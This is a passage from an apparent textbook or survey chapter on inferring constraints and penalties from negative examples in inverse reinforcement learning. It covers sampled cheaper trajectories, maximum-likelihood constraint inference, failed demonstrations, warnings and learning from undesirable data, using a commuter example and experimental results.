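A learner can sometimes find negative examples in demonstrations without anyone labelling them. Suppose the learner knows that the commuter wants to get home quickly, but it knows nothing about schools or traffic rules. On its map, the one-way street takes 8 minutes and the main road takes 12. A competent driver who still takes the main road probably has a reason that the learner doesn't know about.

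This inference needs a *nominal reward*, the part of the reward the learner already knows. If a plan beats the demonstration on the nominal reward and breaks no known rule, the learner treats it as a negative example. In the rocket example, such plans gave lower bounds on two penalties. Most of the methods below instead infer a *constraint*, which rules out certain states or actions altogether. This is called *inverse constraint learning*.

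A constraint, unlike a penalty, has no size to estimate, which helps because demonstrations give almost no information about the size of large penalties. Constraints also suit rules that hold whatever the task is. For example, a self-driving car has to avoid collisions on every trip, no matter how much time it could save by risking one.

### Sampling cheaper trajectories

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned the inference into an algorithm that uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The learner has demonstrations of one or more tasks that have different starts and goals but share an unknown constraint. It knows each task's cost function, how actions change the state, and which actions are physically possible.

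If a demonstration is the cheapest safe way to do its task, every cheaper trajectory that obeys the known rules must be unsafe somewhere. The algorithm collects such trajectories and looks for an unsafe region that explains them:

1. For each demonstration, start from one trajectory that has the same start and goal but costs less.
2. Pick a random direction in the space of trajectories and move a random distance along it, staying among the cheaper trajectories. Record the result and repeat. This is *hit-and-run sampling*, and in the long run it covers the whole set evenly.
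3. Divide the space into cells and give each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.
4. Use an integer program to find values that satisfy two conditions:

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each sampled trajectory

5. To find out which cells *must* be unsafe, set each undecided cell to safe in turn and solve the program again. If there is no solution, that cell is certainly unsafe.

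Step 2 is the hardest because finding a lower-cost trajectory is a planning problem. This problem is easiest when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. The lower-cost trajectories then form an ellipsoid, and solving a quadratic equation gives the distance to its boundary in any direction.

Cells can represent properties other than location. In one experiment, a simulated robot would slip on steep ground, so Chou and colleagues divided the possible slopes into cells. A single demonstration was enough to recover the exact slope limit.

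### Finding the unsafe part of a rejected path

The second condition in step 4 is weak because it requires only that at least one cell along the path be unsafe. Other demonstrations can narrow down which one.

Suppose a demonstrator moves one square at a time on a grid, never diagonally, and wants the shortest safe path. Three unknown cells, A, B and C, lie in a row between the start and the goal. The direct path takes four moves, but the demonstrator goes around the cells in six, so at least one of the three is unsafe. In a second task, the demonstrator crosses the row through B, so B is safe. A third task begins at the original start and ends at B. The direct path takes two moves and passes only through A, but the demonstrator takes a four-move path that avoids A, so A is unsafe.

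| Evidence | Condition | Possible sets of unsafe cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 |
| First demonstration avoids A, B and C | O(A) + O(B) + O(C) ≥ 1 | 7 |
| Second demonstration passes through B | O(B) = 0 | 3 |
| Third demonstration avoids A on the way to B | O(A) + O(B) ≥ 1 | 2 |

A must now be unsafe, since setting it to safe would contradict the last two rows. C could still be either safe or unsafe, because A alone explains the first detour.

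The third demonstration was informative because of where it started and ended. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) builds on this by choosing starts and goals for which a new demonstration should reduce uncertainty about the constraint.

A long rejected path gives little information about which cells are unsafe. If a path visits T cells and its two ends are safe, rejecting it rules out at most one in 2^(T−2) of the possible unsafe sets. That limit is one in eight for the direct path above and one in 262,144 for a path of 20 cells. A rejected path that differs from a safe one in only one cell can rule out half of the possible sets.

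Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and sample lower-cost replacements for short segments. This works when costs add up along the path, because a lower-cost segment then always lowers the total. A replacement that changes one cell is a near miss in Winston's sense, but it is more informative than the near miss on the drive home because here the demonstrator passed up a lower-cost trajectory.

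They measured the benefit on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. There are about 34 million possible unsafe sets at the start. The table gives the number that remained after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Using only the safe paths | Adding the cheaper, rejected paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration could separate the last three, because they differ in two cells and no task on this grid has a better-scoring path that goes through only one of those cells.

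### What no demonstration can reveal

Chou and colleagues prove more generally that the learner can be certain a cell is unsafe only if the cell is within one step of a safe one. This is because the learner has to know that all the other cells on a rejected path are safe. If a robot avoids a pond, the learner can become certain about a strip along the edge, no wider than the robot's longest step, but never about the middle. The strip is enough to keep another robot out if it has no gaps.

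Negatives derived this way often leave gaps. If the cost is path length, a demonstrator who walks in a straight line provides no negative examples, because no path is shorter. The learner also can't be certain about cells along the middle of a long straight edge, since no shortcut passes through just one of them. And a system with little freedom of movement may have only one way to get from start to goal, which leaves no alternative to use as a negative.

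The method guarantees that every cell the learner marks as certainly unsafe is unsafe, provided that the unsafe region is at least as thick as one step and the demonstrations are optimal. The guarantee is looser for continuous motion, where the learner can also mark safe cells near the unsafe region as certainly unsafe.

The main practical problem is the size of the grid. The position and orientation of a robot's hand take six numbers, so ten divisions of each would give a million cells. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaced the cells with simple shapes such as boxes, so the learner only has to find where the sides are. From two demonstrations, the method recovered the exact limits on how fast a simulated quadrotor could rotate.

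If the number of boxes needed to represent the region is unknown, the learner can add boxes until they fit the data. With too few, it may label safe states unsafe. Allowing more boxes than necessary preserves the guarantee but leaves more states undecided.

The same experiments show why it matters how a learner assigns blame among the states of a rejected trajectory. When a robot arm pushed a block, the sampler couldn't vary short segments because the arm had too little control over the block. The integer program still classified states perfectly, but a neural network trained on the same trajectories struggled. Chou and colleagues attribute the network's difficulty to its failure to represent that a rejected trajectory may contain only one unsafe state.

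### Which constraint is most likely

Several unsafe regions usually fit the same demonstrations, and the integer program has no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. They start from the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R), where R is its nominal reward. With a constraint C, the probability of N independent demonstrations is

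P(D|C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)^N

Here Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that C permits. If C rules out any demonstration, the probability is zero.

The rewards are fixed, so a constraint can raise this probability only by making Z smaller. Suppose C rules out behaviour that had a total probability m before. Z then shrinks to 1 − m of its old value, and the likelihood of the demonstrations is multiplied by

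(1 − m)^(−N)

If the constraint and no constraint start out equally likely and m is 0.6, one demonstration makes the constraint 2.5 times as likely as no constraint. Ten demonstrations make it about 9,500 times as likely.

For the commuter, a model whose reward counts only minutes, with β = 1, predicts the one-way street on 94% of trips. After ten trips on the main road, forbidding the one-way street raises the likelihood of those trips by a factor of about 900 billion. Forbidding a wrong-way street that saves no time would hardly change it. The method therefore finds mistakes that the nominal reward makes tempting, much as Armstrong's criterion requires, but it does not account for how harmful they are.

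#### Adding constraints one at a time

If the learner could forbid any combination of states and actions, the most likely constraint would forbid everything that the demonstrator didn't do. This is the trivial reward of 0 and −1 again. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by considering only small constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature:

1. Predict how the demonstrator would behave under the nominal reward and the constraints found so far.
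2. For each candidate, calculate the share of predicted trajectories that would include it at least once.
3. Discard any candidate that appears in a demonstration, and select the one with the largest share.
4. Add it if it brings the predictions sufficiently closer to the demonstrations. Otherwise, stop.

This greedy search can miss the best combination, but after two steps, its constraints rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair would. For any number of steps, the figure is at least about 63%.

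Step 4 measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrated and predicted trajectories. Each new constraint reduces the divergence by −log(1 − m). Scobee and Sastry settled on a threshold of 0.1, which accepts any constraint that rules out more than about 9.5% of the predicted behaviour. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. With a single demonstration, it would accept a constraint that makes the data only 1.1 times as likely, so false constraints are a serious risk when data are scarce.

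In experiments on a 9-by-9 grid, false constraints became rarer as the number of demonstrations rose. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the data closely, but many of the constraints were wrong. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the method correctly found forbidden states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed.

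Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected an obstacle in the middle but also marked three free cells. It left some of the obstacle's cells unmarked, since nobody was likely to reach them once the others were off limits.

### Constraints as neural networks

Checking every state one by one is impossible for a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous numbers. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network ζ(s,a) instead. Its output is close to 1 if action a is permitted in state s and close to 0 if it is forbidden. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

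(average of ∇log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ over the learner's trajectories)

The update has the same form as the maximum entropy gradient. The first part makes the network more permissive where the demonstrator went, and the second makes it stricter where the learner goes. Between updates, the learner trains a policy to earn as much nominal reward as the current network permits, so the learner's own behaviour provides the better-looking plans. An extra term pushes the network's outputs towards 1, which makes it less likely to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do.

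In one test, an agent earned points for driving onto certain squares of a track. It was supposed to do laps, but it could score more by going back and forth over one square. The demonstrator drove laps and scored less, and from this the learner inferred a constraint that stopped the agent from going back and forth. In tests with two simulated walking robots that weren't allowed to go too far backwards, the method also matched the demonstrator.

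A version of adversarial imitation that used the nominal reward did equally well on these tasks, but its constraints didn't transfer to other robots. Anwar and colleagues took the constraints learned from a four-legged robot and applied them to a simpler robot and to one with two disabled legs. With the constraints from their method, both new robots performed as well as an expert. The constraints from adversarial imitation were so restrictive that the robots earned less reward than they would have by ignoring constraints.

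#### States with no way out

Transfer can fail even when the learner makes no mistakes. For example, a law-abiding driver never enters a street that has no legal exit, so the learner can't infer from the recordings whether the street itself is forbidden or only the illegal turn at the end.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is a general problem. Safe demonstrators avoid the *failure set*, such as the positions where a car has hit a tree. They also avoid the larger set of all states from which failure is inevitable, such as being a metre from the tree at high speed. Avoiding the larger set leads to the same optimal behaviour as avoiding only the failure set, so no safe demonstration can distinguish the two. A perfect learner recovers the larger set if the demonstrator visits every state from which failure is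 avoidable.

This larger set depends on the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues trained one learner on demonstrations from an agile simulated car and another on those from a sluggish one, with about 200 start-goal pairs. Both cars had to avoid the same round obstacle, but the sluggish car's learned constraint covered more space around it. Imposing that constraint on the agile car would make it needlessly cautious.

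Transfer from a very agile vehicle to a sluggish one works better, because the learned set is close to the obstacle itself and the sluggish car's planner can add its own safety margin. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly used agile systems, which hides the problem. They suggest collecting demonstrations from several vehicles and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids.

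#### Inventing the better-looking plans

The learner in Anwar and colleagues' method has to try out its policies, and some of them will break the constraint. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the amount of exploration needed, but even a little may be too dangerous outside a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid it by generating the unsafe trajectories in a learned model:

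1. Use the demonstrations to train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration and add random noise to its actions.
3. Run both the original and the altered actions through the model, and add up the reward of each. Include an estimate of the future reward from the final state, so that a shortcut into a dead end doesn't look good.
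4. If the altered version scores higher, train the constraint network to mark it as unsafe.

If the demonstrator is optimal and the model and estimates are exact, any altered stretch that scores higher must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise, the demonstrator could have done better by following that stretch and then continuing as well as possible, which contradicts the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal.

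Zhang and colleagues also use the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, a standard test for an optimum under constraints. The idea is that if a small change to the demonstration would increase the reward, some constraint must be blocking it.

Across four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The best competing method scored 0.43, although it also had data from trajectories that might break the constraint. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97% compared with that competitor, but lost some reward on three of them.

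Step 4 is rather crude in how it identifies unsafe states. The proof implies only one violation per altered stretch, but the training raises the average constraint value over the whole stretch. Zhang and colleagues defend this by noting that a substantial share of the states in such stretches were unsafe in their tests. The integer program's treatment seems safer when a single bad state is enough to make a long trajectory unacceptable.

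### When the nominal reward is wrong

All these methods assume that the rejected plan would have been better without the unknown constraint. If the commuter takes the main road because it has a nice view, a learner that measures only travel time will infer that the faster routes are forbidden.

One reply is to learn the nominal reward from behaviour where the constraint doesn't apply. Scobee and Sastry did this in the obstacle test, using recordings of people crossing the empty floor. The learner could then attribute any change in people's paths to the obstacle. But this requires recordings from before the constraint existed, and there are none for long-standing constraints such as traffic laws.

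*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) allows the learner to be unsure of the cost function. Its method uses the KKT conditions to find constraints under which every demonstration could be locally optimal, and it worked on a simulated robot arm and a quadrotor.

Demonstrators with different tastes can also help. If people who like scenery and people who are in a hurry all avoid the same street, taste becomes a less convincing explanation. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to learn preferences and constraints together. Its algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups and estimates reward weights for each group. It then adds shared constraints with a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's.

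In a test on a 6-by-6 grid, the algorithm learned from ten demonstrations by a simulated traveller who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks. It correctly identified the water that neither could enter, but it also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because neither traveller had gone there. Differing preferences therefore help only at squares that one of the travellers would have wanted to visit. Positive-unlabelled methods address this problem more directly by treating unvisited squares as unlabelled instead of unsafe.

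### When the demonstrator could have done better

A better-looking plan isn't evidence of a constraint if the demonstrator overlooked it. Suppose a commuter doesn't notice a faster, ten-minute route through a supermarket car park, which breaks no rule. A learner that assumes the commuter always takes the best permitted route will wrongly infer that this one is forbidden.

The simplest protection is a margin. If a demonstration might cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best safe plan, the learner should count a plan as unsafe only if it costs less than

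c / (1 + δ)

where c is the cost of the demonstration. Suppose the commuter might be 20% slower than necessary. Only routes under ten minutes then count, so the learner forbids the one-way street and spares both the car park and the side street. A larger margin prevents more false constraints, but with a margin of 50% even the one-way street would escape.

In 2018, Chou and colleagues tried a graded version with people steering a simulated car. They treated any path with a cost below 90% of the recorded path's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The resulting map had the largest errors in the paper, as they had expected, because some labels were bound to be wrong. Their 2019 method can also discard some of the supposedly unsafe trajectories when no constraint explains all of them.

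Newer methods still have this problem. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the position of a boundary from a single demonstration, they got −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, though the true value was −3 for both. They link the larger error to a demonstration that was further from optimal.

Scobee and Sastry's model can handle inefficient demonstrations because it assumes people occasionally choose worse plans. But if the commuter violates a constraint even once, say by driving the wrong way by mistake, the likelihood of that constraint drops to zero, however many careful trips there are. Somebody has to remove such trips from the data first.

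A demonstrator may also be skilled but have poor equipment. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers people who control a robot through a limited interface, such as a joystick that moves only some of the robot's joints at a time. They may take a long route because the joystick requires it, and a learner that ignores this could mistake the joystick's limits for rules about the world. The paper's method learns from progress towards the goal instead of copying the person's actions, so the robot can take shorter routes.

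### When the reason was only a preference

Nothing forbids the side street, but the commuter avoids it because of a mild preference worth two minutes. If the commuter is a careful driver (β = 5), there is a 94% chance that none of ten recorded trips uses the side street. After Scobee and Sastry's method forbids the one-way street, its nominal model (with β = 1) predicts the side street on 73% of trips. Forbidding the side street as well makes ten trips without it about 500,000 times more likely, so the method forbids it too.

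The mistake makes no difference until roadworks close the main road. The learner then regards both remaining routes as impossible and can't get home.

Constrained reinforcement learning can represent softer rules by giving each violation a cost and setting a budget for the total. Anwar and colleagues describe this option but learn only constraints with a budget of zero, arguing that safety rules and physical limits are often absolute. That is reasonable for walls, but less so for a rule such as avoiding streets near schools, which may allow exceptions.

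*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It treats the safety of undemonstrated states as uncertain and keeps their Q-values below those of demonstrated ones, but doesn't forbid them, so an agent that ends up in one can still look for a way back to safety. For the commuter, both the side street and the one-way street would remain available, and the learner would need other evidence to tell which is worse.

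Extreme examples could help distinguish preferences from prohibitions. If a commuter takes a side street they usually avoid when it saves 20 minutes, but still refuses a one-way street for the same saving, then avoiding the side street was only a preference, while the one-way street is either forbidden or carries a penalty equivalent to at least 20 minutes.

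## Getting negatives from people: failures, warnings and interventions

A learner that works out for itself which routes are forbidden can wrongly forbid the car park or the side street, because nobody has told it whether either is bad. People can tell it in at least three ways. They can provide a failed attempt, such as a recording of a student driver's botched trip. They can give a warning by deliberately demonstrating what not to do. Or they can watch the learner act and intervene by taking over when it does something wrong.

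| | What it reveals about the mistake | What it costs or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | Something went wrong, but most of the attempt may have been fine | Little if recordings exist, since people only have to label them, but somebody has to have failed |
| Warning | Most of what it shows is wrong, but it may not resemble any mistake the learner would make | Somebody has to stage it, in a simulator if the real thing is dangerous |
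| Intervention | A person objected to what the learner was doing at about that moment | Somebody has to keep watching and react in time, while the learner comes close to real mistakes |

### Failed attempts

A successful demonstration is worth imitating even if it isn't perfect. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* that a failed demonstration is more ambiguous, because it may be wrong throughout or in only one respect. If a student driver gets home but drives the wrong way down one street, an algorithm that learned to avoid everything about the trip would also learn to avoid getting home.

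Their method extends maximum causal entropy IRL. The learner's policy has to match the feature expectations of the successes while moving away from those of the failures:

maximise H(π) + θ·z − (λ/2)|θ|²

subject to μ_policy = μ_success and μ_policy − μ_failed = z

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, z lists how far the learner is from the failures on each feature, θ weights those differences, and λ keeps the weights from growing too large. The solution has two sets of reward weights, w_S from the successes and w_F from the failures. The learner finds them by repeating these steps:

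1. Find the softmax policy for the reward (w_S + w_F)·φ.
2. Compute its feature expectations, once from the starting points of the successes and once from those of the failures.
3. Move w_S a small step in the direction of μ_success − μ_policy.
4. Set w_F = (μ_policy − μ_failed)/λ.
5. Reduce λ slightly, unless it has reached a chosen minimum.

If the learner enters fewer wrong-way streets than the failed drivers did, step 4 gives wrong-way streets a negative weight, which pushes the learner further from the failures.

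This push doesn't fade as the learner improves, unlike the gradient in ordinary maximum entropy IRL. If each failed trip includes one wrong-way street, w_F for that feature stays close to −1/λ even when the learner never enters a wrong-way street. But the size of the penalty then depends on λ. A minimum λ of 1 gives a penalty of about 1, and a minimum of 0.02 gives about 50, so the designer again chooses the severity, as in maximum margin planning.

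#### A failure that is partly right

Suppose the successful and failed trips all end at home, but each failed trip includes one wrong-way street. Early in training, the learner gets home on 80% of its trips and enters 0.4 wrong-way streets per trip. Later it matches the successes. With λ fixed at 1, the failures contribute these weights:

| Feature | Successes | Failures | Learner, early | w_F, early | Learner, late | w_F, late |
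|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals home | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong-way streets | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

At first, the failures slightly lower the reward for getting home, because the failed drivers got home more often than the learner does. Meanwhile, the successes keep raising w_S for that feature. The penalty from the failures disappears as the learner gets home more often. There is no such conflict over wrong-way streets, because the successes and the failures both lower the reward for driving on them.

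If the successful and failed demonstrations start from the same places, w_F equals (μ_success − μ_failed)/λ once the learner matches the successes. A failure that is a near miss in Winston's sense therefore affects only the weight on the feature that made it a failure.

The early stage also shows why λ should start large. If it were 0.1 from the start, the weight on arriving home would begin at −2. The next policy might then get home less often, which would make the weight more negative still. The successes could correct this only gradually, because w_S moves in small steps while step 4 recalculates w_F from scratch. Shiarlis and colleagues warn that this mismatch can make the method oscillate. They therefore *anneal* λ, starting it so large that the failures barely affect the learner and then lowering it. In their experiments this made learning more stable, though sometimes slower.

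#### Three kinds of failure

Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target in a grid with a moving obstacle. Programs generated the successes and failures by following different rewards, in three combinations:

| Scenario | What the successful demonstrator sought | What the failing demonstrator sought |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | The target, while avoiding the obstacle | The obstacle |
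| Overlapping | The target, while avoiding the obstacle | The obstacle and the target |
| Complementary | The target only | The obstacle only |

In all three scenarios, the learner that used failures scored higher on the successful demonstrator's reward than one that used only successes. In the overlapping scenario, the learner that used failures still headed quickly for the target, as expected from the two-feature example, even though the failing demonstrator had done so too.

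The benefit of failures is clearest in the complementary scenario, where the successes contained no sign that the obstacle mattered. The learner that used failures avoided the obstacle even more than the successful demonstrator had. Step 3 stops changing the weights only when the learner matches the successes, so failures should have the most influence on whatever the successes do not determine.

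Failures still helped when there were many more successes. In the contrasting scenario, Shiarlis and colleagues kept the failures to five starting positions and raised the number for successes from 5 to 2,000, and the method still outperformed learning from successes alone. The reward learned from successes alone was flat around the obstacle, and adding failures lowered it there.

They also collected data for a real telepresence robot. An expert recorded 47 trajectories by driving it up to a person while avoiding someone else standing or walking nearby. Deliberately driving a real robot into people would have been dangerous, so the 59 failed trajectories came from a simulator, in which the driver ran into people, followed them or stopped right next to them. These were warnings by the definitions above, since the driver wasn't trying to succeed.

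The true reward for this task was unknown, so Shiarlis and colleagues used ordinary IRL to learn one reward from the expert's trajectories and another from the failed ones. They treated these as the true rewards and generated new demonstrations from them. Their method did better than ordinary IRL on the first reward and about the same on the second. The problem was realistically large, with 837,808 states, but recovering a reward that IRL had produced is easier than producing behaviour that people are comfortable with.

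### Working out when an attempt went wrong

Feature expectations discard the order of events, which often helps locate the mistake. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to find *trap states*, from which the goal is no longer reachable. For example, a robot that must push an object to a target is in a trap state once the object falls off the table.

They assume that every failed trajectory starts outside a trap and ends inside one, so later states are more likely to be traps. The weight on step t of a trajectory with T steps is

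w(t) = 1 − (1 − (exp(αt) − 1)/(exp(αT) − 1))^t

where α controls how strongly the weights favour the end. With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the weights at steps 2, 5 and 8 are 0.02, 0.33 and 0.97. A neural network then learns a reward by regression, with a target of w(t) for each state in a successful trajectory and −w(t) for each state in a failed one.

In the harder of two mazes with traps, this method's average return was 201, compared with 114 for the best of six other methods. In the easier one, the scores were 253 and 196. The method also did better in a maze without traps, by 273 to 208, but it only matched maximum entropy IRL on a simple reaching task for a robot arm. Replacing the time weights with a constant +1 and −1 lowered the returns in both mazes, so weighting by time helped. People supplied only successes in these experiments, and the agent collected the failures by practising.

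Time weighting suits mistakes that can't be undone. But suppose a student drives the wrong way down a street in the second minute and then gets home safely. If the instructor labels this trip a failure, time weighting penalizes arriving home the most.

A person can also help by dividing the task into stages. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), an expert demonstrates the whole task once or twice and marks the subgoals. To park a car, for instance, the driver first has to reach the right place to turn. The agent tries each stage, and the expert demonstrates again only the stages where it fails. The agent also learns from its failed attempts, using an update based on the one by Shiarlis and colleagues. Because each failure covers a single stage, fewer steps could have caused it, but the expert has to know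 where the stages divide.

### Warnings

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh object that a failed attempt doesn't exactly show what not to do, since it may contain desirable behaviour. They prefer negative demonstrators who aim for the wrong thing. Each demonstrator has a *proficiency* between −1, for someone who seeks whatever an expert avoids, and +1, for an expert.

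The method represents the reward as a Gaussian process, a flexible model in which similar states tend to have similar rewards. To relate demonstrators with proficiencies l₁ and l₂, it multiplies the usual similarity between two states by

cos(π|l₁ − l₂|/2)

This factor is 1 for two experts, so they share a reward. It is −1 for an expert and a fully negative demonstrator, so one should avoid what the other seeks. It is 0 for an expert and someone with a proficiency of 0, so the second person's behaviour has no bearing on the expert's reward.

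The test used a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects, where being near one colour was good or bad depending on whether another was close by. The table shows how much value the learned policy lost compared with the best policy, averaged over eight runs. The total number of demonstrations is the same across each row:

| Demonstrations | All positive | 30% negative | 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
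| 40 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 320 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 640 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

A set of 160 demonstrations with 30% negatives worked better than 320 all-positive ones. By 640 demonstrations, that mixture no longer had an advantage. The last column is too erratic to identify the best proportion, although it makes sense that five positives and five negatives did badly, since five successes give little information about where to go.

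These negative demonstrators were programs that knew the reward and acted against it. On the drive home, one of them would circle past schools and drive against traffic wherever it could. That would show which parts of town to avoid, but a half-trained learner is unlikely to make a mistake like that, so the demonstration fails the first half of Armstrong's criterion. A person staging a warning might do better by exaggerating one tempting mistake and driving the rest of the trip normally.

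#### Demonstrations from novices

*Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of 24 people trying to swing up and balance a pole on a simulated cart. Each person had made 90 attempts of 30 seconds in an earlier study. The positives were the best of each person's last 30 attempts, and the negatives were failures from the first 30.

One method describes a task by how much time a trajectory spends in each region of the state space. It adds up these distributions for the positive demonstrations, subtracts those for the negative ones, and steers the robot to divide its time among the regions according to the result.

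With three positive and three negative demonstrations per person, the controller kept the pole up longer than the participants had and did significantly better than a controller that learned from positives alone. However, the positive-only example that Kalinowska and colleagues show uses three demonstrations, so part of the gain may have come from having twice as much data. The negatives were ordinary failed attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate warnings.

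In one example, a controller that learned from three negative demonstrations and no positive ones got the pole upright, though only after about 20 seconds. In a novice's failures, the pole is mostly somewhere other than upright, so subtracting them leaves the upright position. Kalinowska and colleagues expect learning from negatives alone to be impractical for most tasks.

Their test with a simulated robot arm gives a fairer comparison. The arm had to wipe a table without touching an object on it, and each set of demonstrations produced ten trials:

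- Five positives led to some collisions.
- Two negatives led to very few collisions, but the arm left much of the table unwiped.
- Three positives and two negatives led to no failures, and the median trial covered the whole table.

Here the total stayed at five demonstrations, and exchanging two positives for negatives still helped.

### Learning mainly from bad behaviour

Sometimes good demonstrations are the scarce ones. A company may have thousands of hours of ordinary driving that nobody has sorted, plus a small file of known traffic violations. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025), in *No Experts, No Problem*, study how to learn from this combination. Their earlier paper, *UNIQ* (2024), describes a method of this kind in detail. It looks for a reward r and a policy π that together minimise

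E_bad[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r)

The first term is the average reward of the undesirable demonstrations and the second is the learner's, so the method gives low rewards to the undesirable demonstrations and high rewards to the learner. H(π) is again the entropy of the policy, and ψ stops the rewards from becoming extreme. The reward and the policy have opposing objectives in adversarial imitation, but here both are trained to increase the learner's distance from the undesirable demonstrations.

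The unsorted data come in through two further steps:

1. Estimate how much more common each action is in the bad demonstrations than in the unsorted data. An action that makes up 10% of the first and 2% of the second has a ratio of 5. These ratios let the learner estimate the first term of the objective from the much larger unsorted set.
2. Train the final policy to copy actions from the unsorted data, giving more weight to those with high learned values.

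Because of the second step, the learner gets its good behaviour from good trajectories hidden in the unsorted data. When Hoang and colleagues removed the unsorted data and trained only on undesirable demonstrations, the method failed to learn a correct policy. The method therefore needs some successful trajectories in its data, although they don't have to be labelled.

They tested the method on simulated robots that earn a return for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. In the table, the unsorted data contained 400 safe and 1,600 undesirable trajectories. Each cell gives the return, then the cost:

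| Task | Copying all the unsorted data | UNIQ | Learning from safe demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, goals | 27.1, 48.8 | 23.4, 27.1 | 25.9, 26.0 |
| Car, goals | 34.1, 52.0 | 27.9, 31.0 | 26.2, 23.6 |
| Simple robot, buttons | 29.2, 118.7 | 10.3, 19.1 | 16.4, 29.1 |
| Car, buttons | 21.0, 191.4 | 5.1, 65.8 | 4.4, 56.7 |

UNIQ cut the cost substantially on every task. It also lost a lot of return on the button tasks, but for the car most of that loss came from behaving safely, since even the safe demonstrations led to a return of only 4.4. For the simple robot, UNIQ's cost was lower than the safe demonstrations produced, but its return was also more than a third lower, so it was probably avoiding some acceptable behaviour as well. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an undesirable trajectory may contain good actions, which their method doesn't try to extract.

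The method also depends on how many good trajectories the unsorted data contains. When only about one in 17 unsorted trajectories was safe, the car's cost on the goal task was 53.1, barely below the 56.2 from copying everything. However, a simulated running robot with a speed limit needed only one undesirable trajectory to reduce its cost to zero.

*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) combines undesirable demonstrations with labelled expert ones and points out that adding a term for avoidance can make the training problem non-convex. Imitation alone often leads to a convex problem, which has no false optima for training to get stuck in. Avoidance can change this because, intuitively, there are many ways to differ from a demonstrator but only one way to match them exactly.

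### Demonstrators who are only slightly wrong

Labelling a trip a failure loses information if the driver was only a bit slow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns each demonstrator a number ε, the most that their behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The learner discards every reward under which any demonstrator's shortfall would exceed their ε, and keeps the rest.

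An imperfect driver can then provide information that a perfect one can't. With the weight on minutes fixed at −1, the commuter's choice of the main road shows that the school penalty is at least 1. Suppose a second driver takes the side street, and somebody who knows this driver says their choices are never more than 2 points worse than the best. The side street scores −11 minus the school penalty and the main road scores −12, so the penalty can't be more than 3. Together, the two choices put the penalty between 1 and 3, and its true value is 2.

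A serious failure could give a bound in the other direction. If an instructor says the one-way street was at least 40 points worse than the main road, the wrong-way penalty must be at least 44. Kim and colleagues note that their method can use known gaps between demonstrators as extra constraints, though their experiments concern imperfect demonstrators and include no labelled failures.

In one experiment, 20 simulated demonstrators each knew the right action at only one of the 20 portals in a grid. The error is how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. Maximum entropy IRL improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fits the pooled behaviour and most demonstrators were wrong at any given portal.

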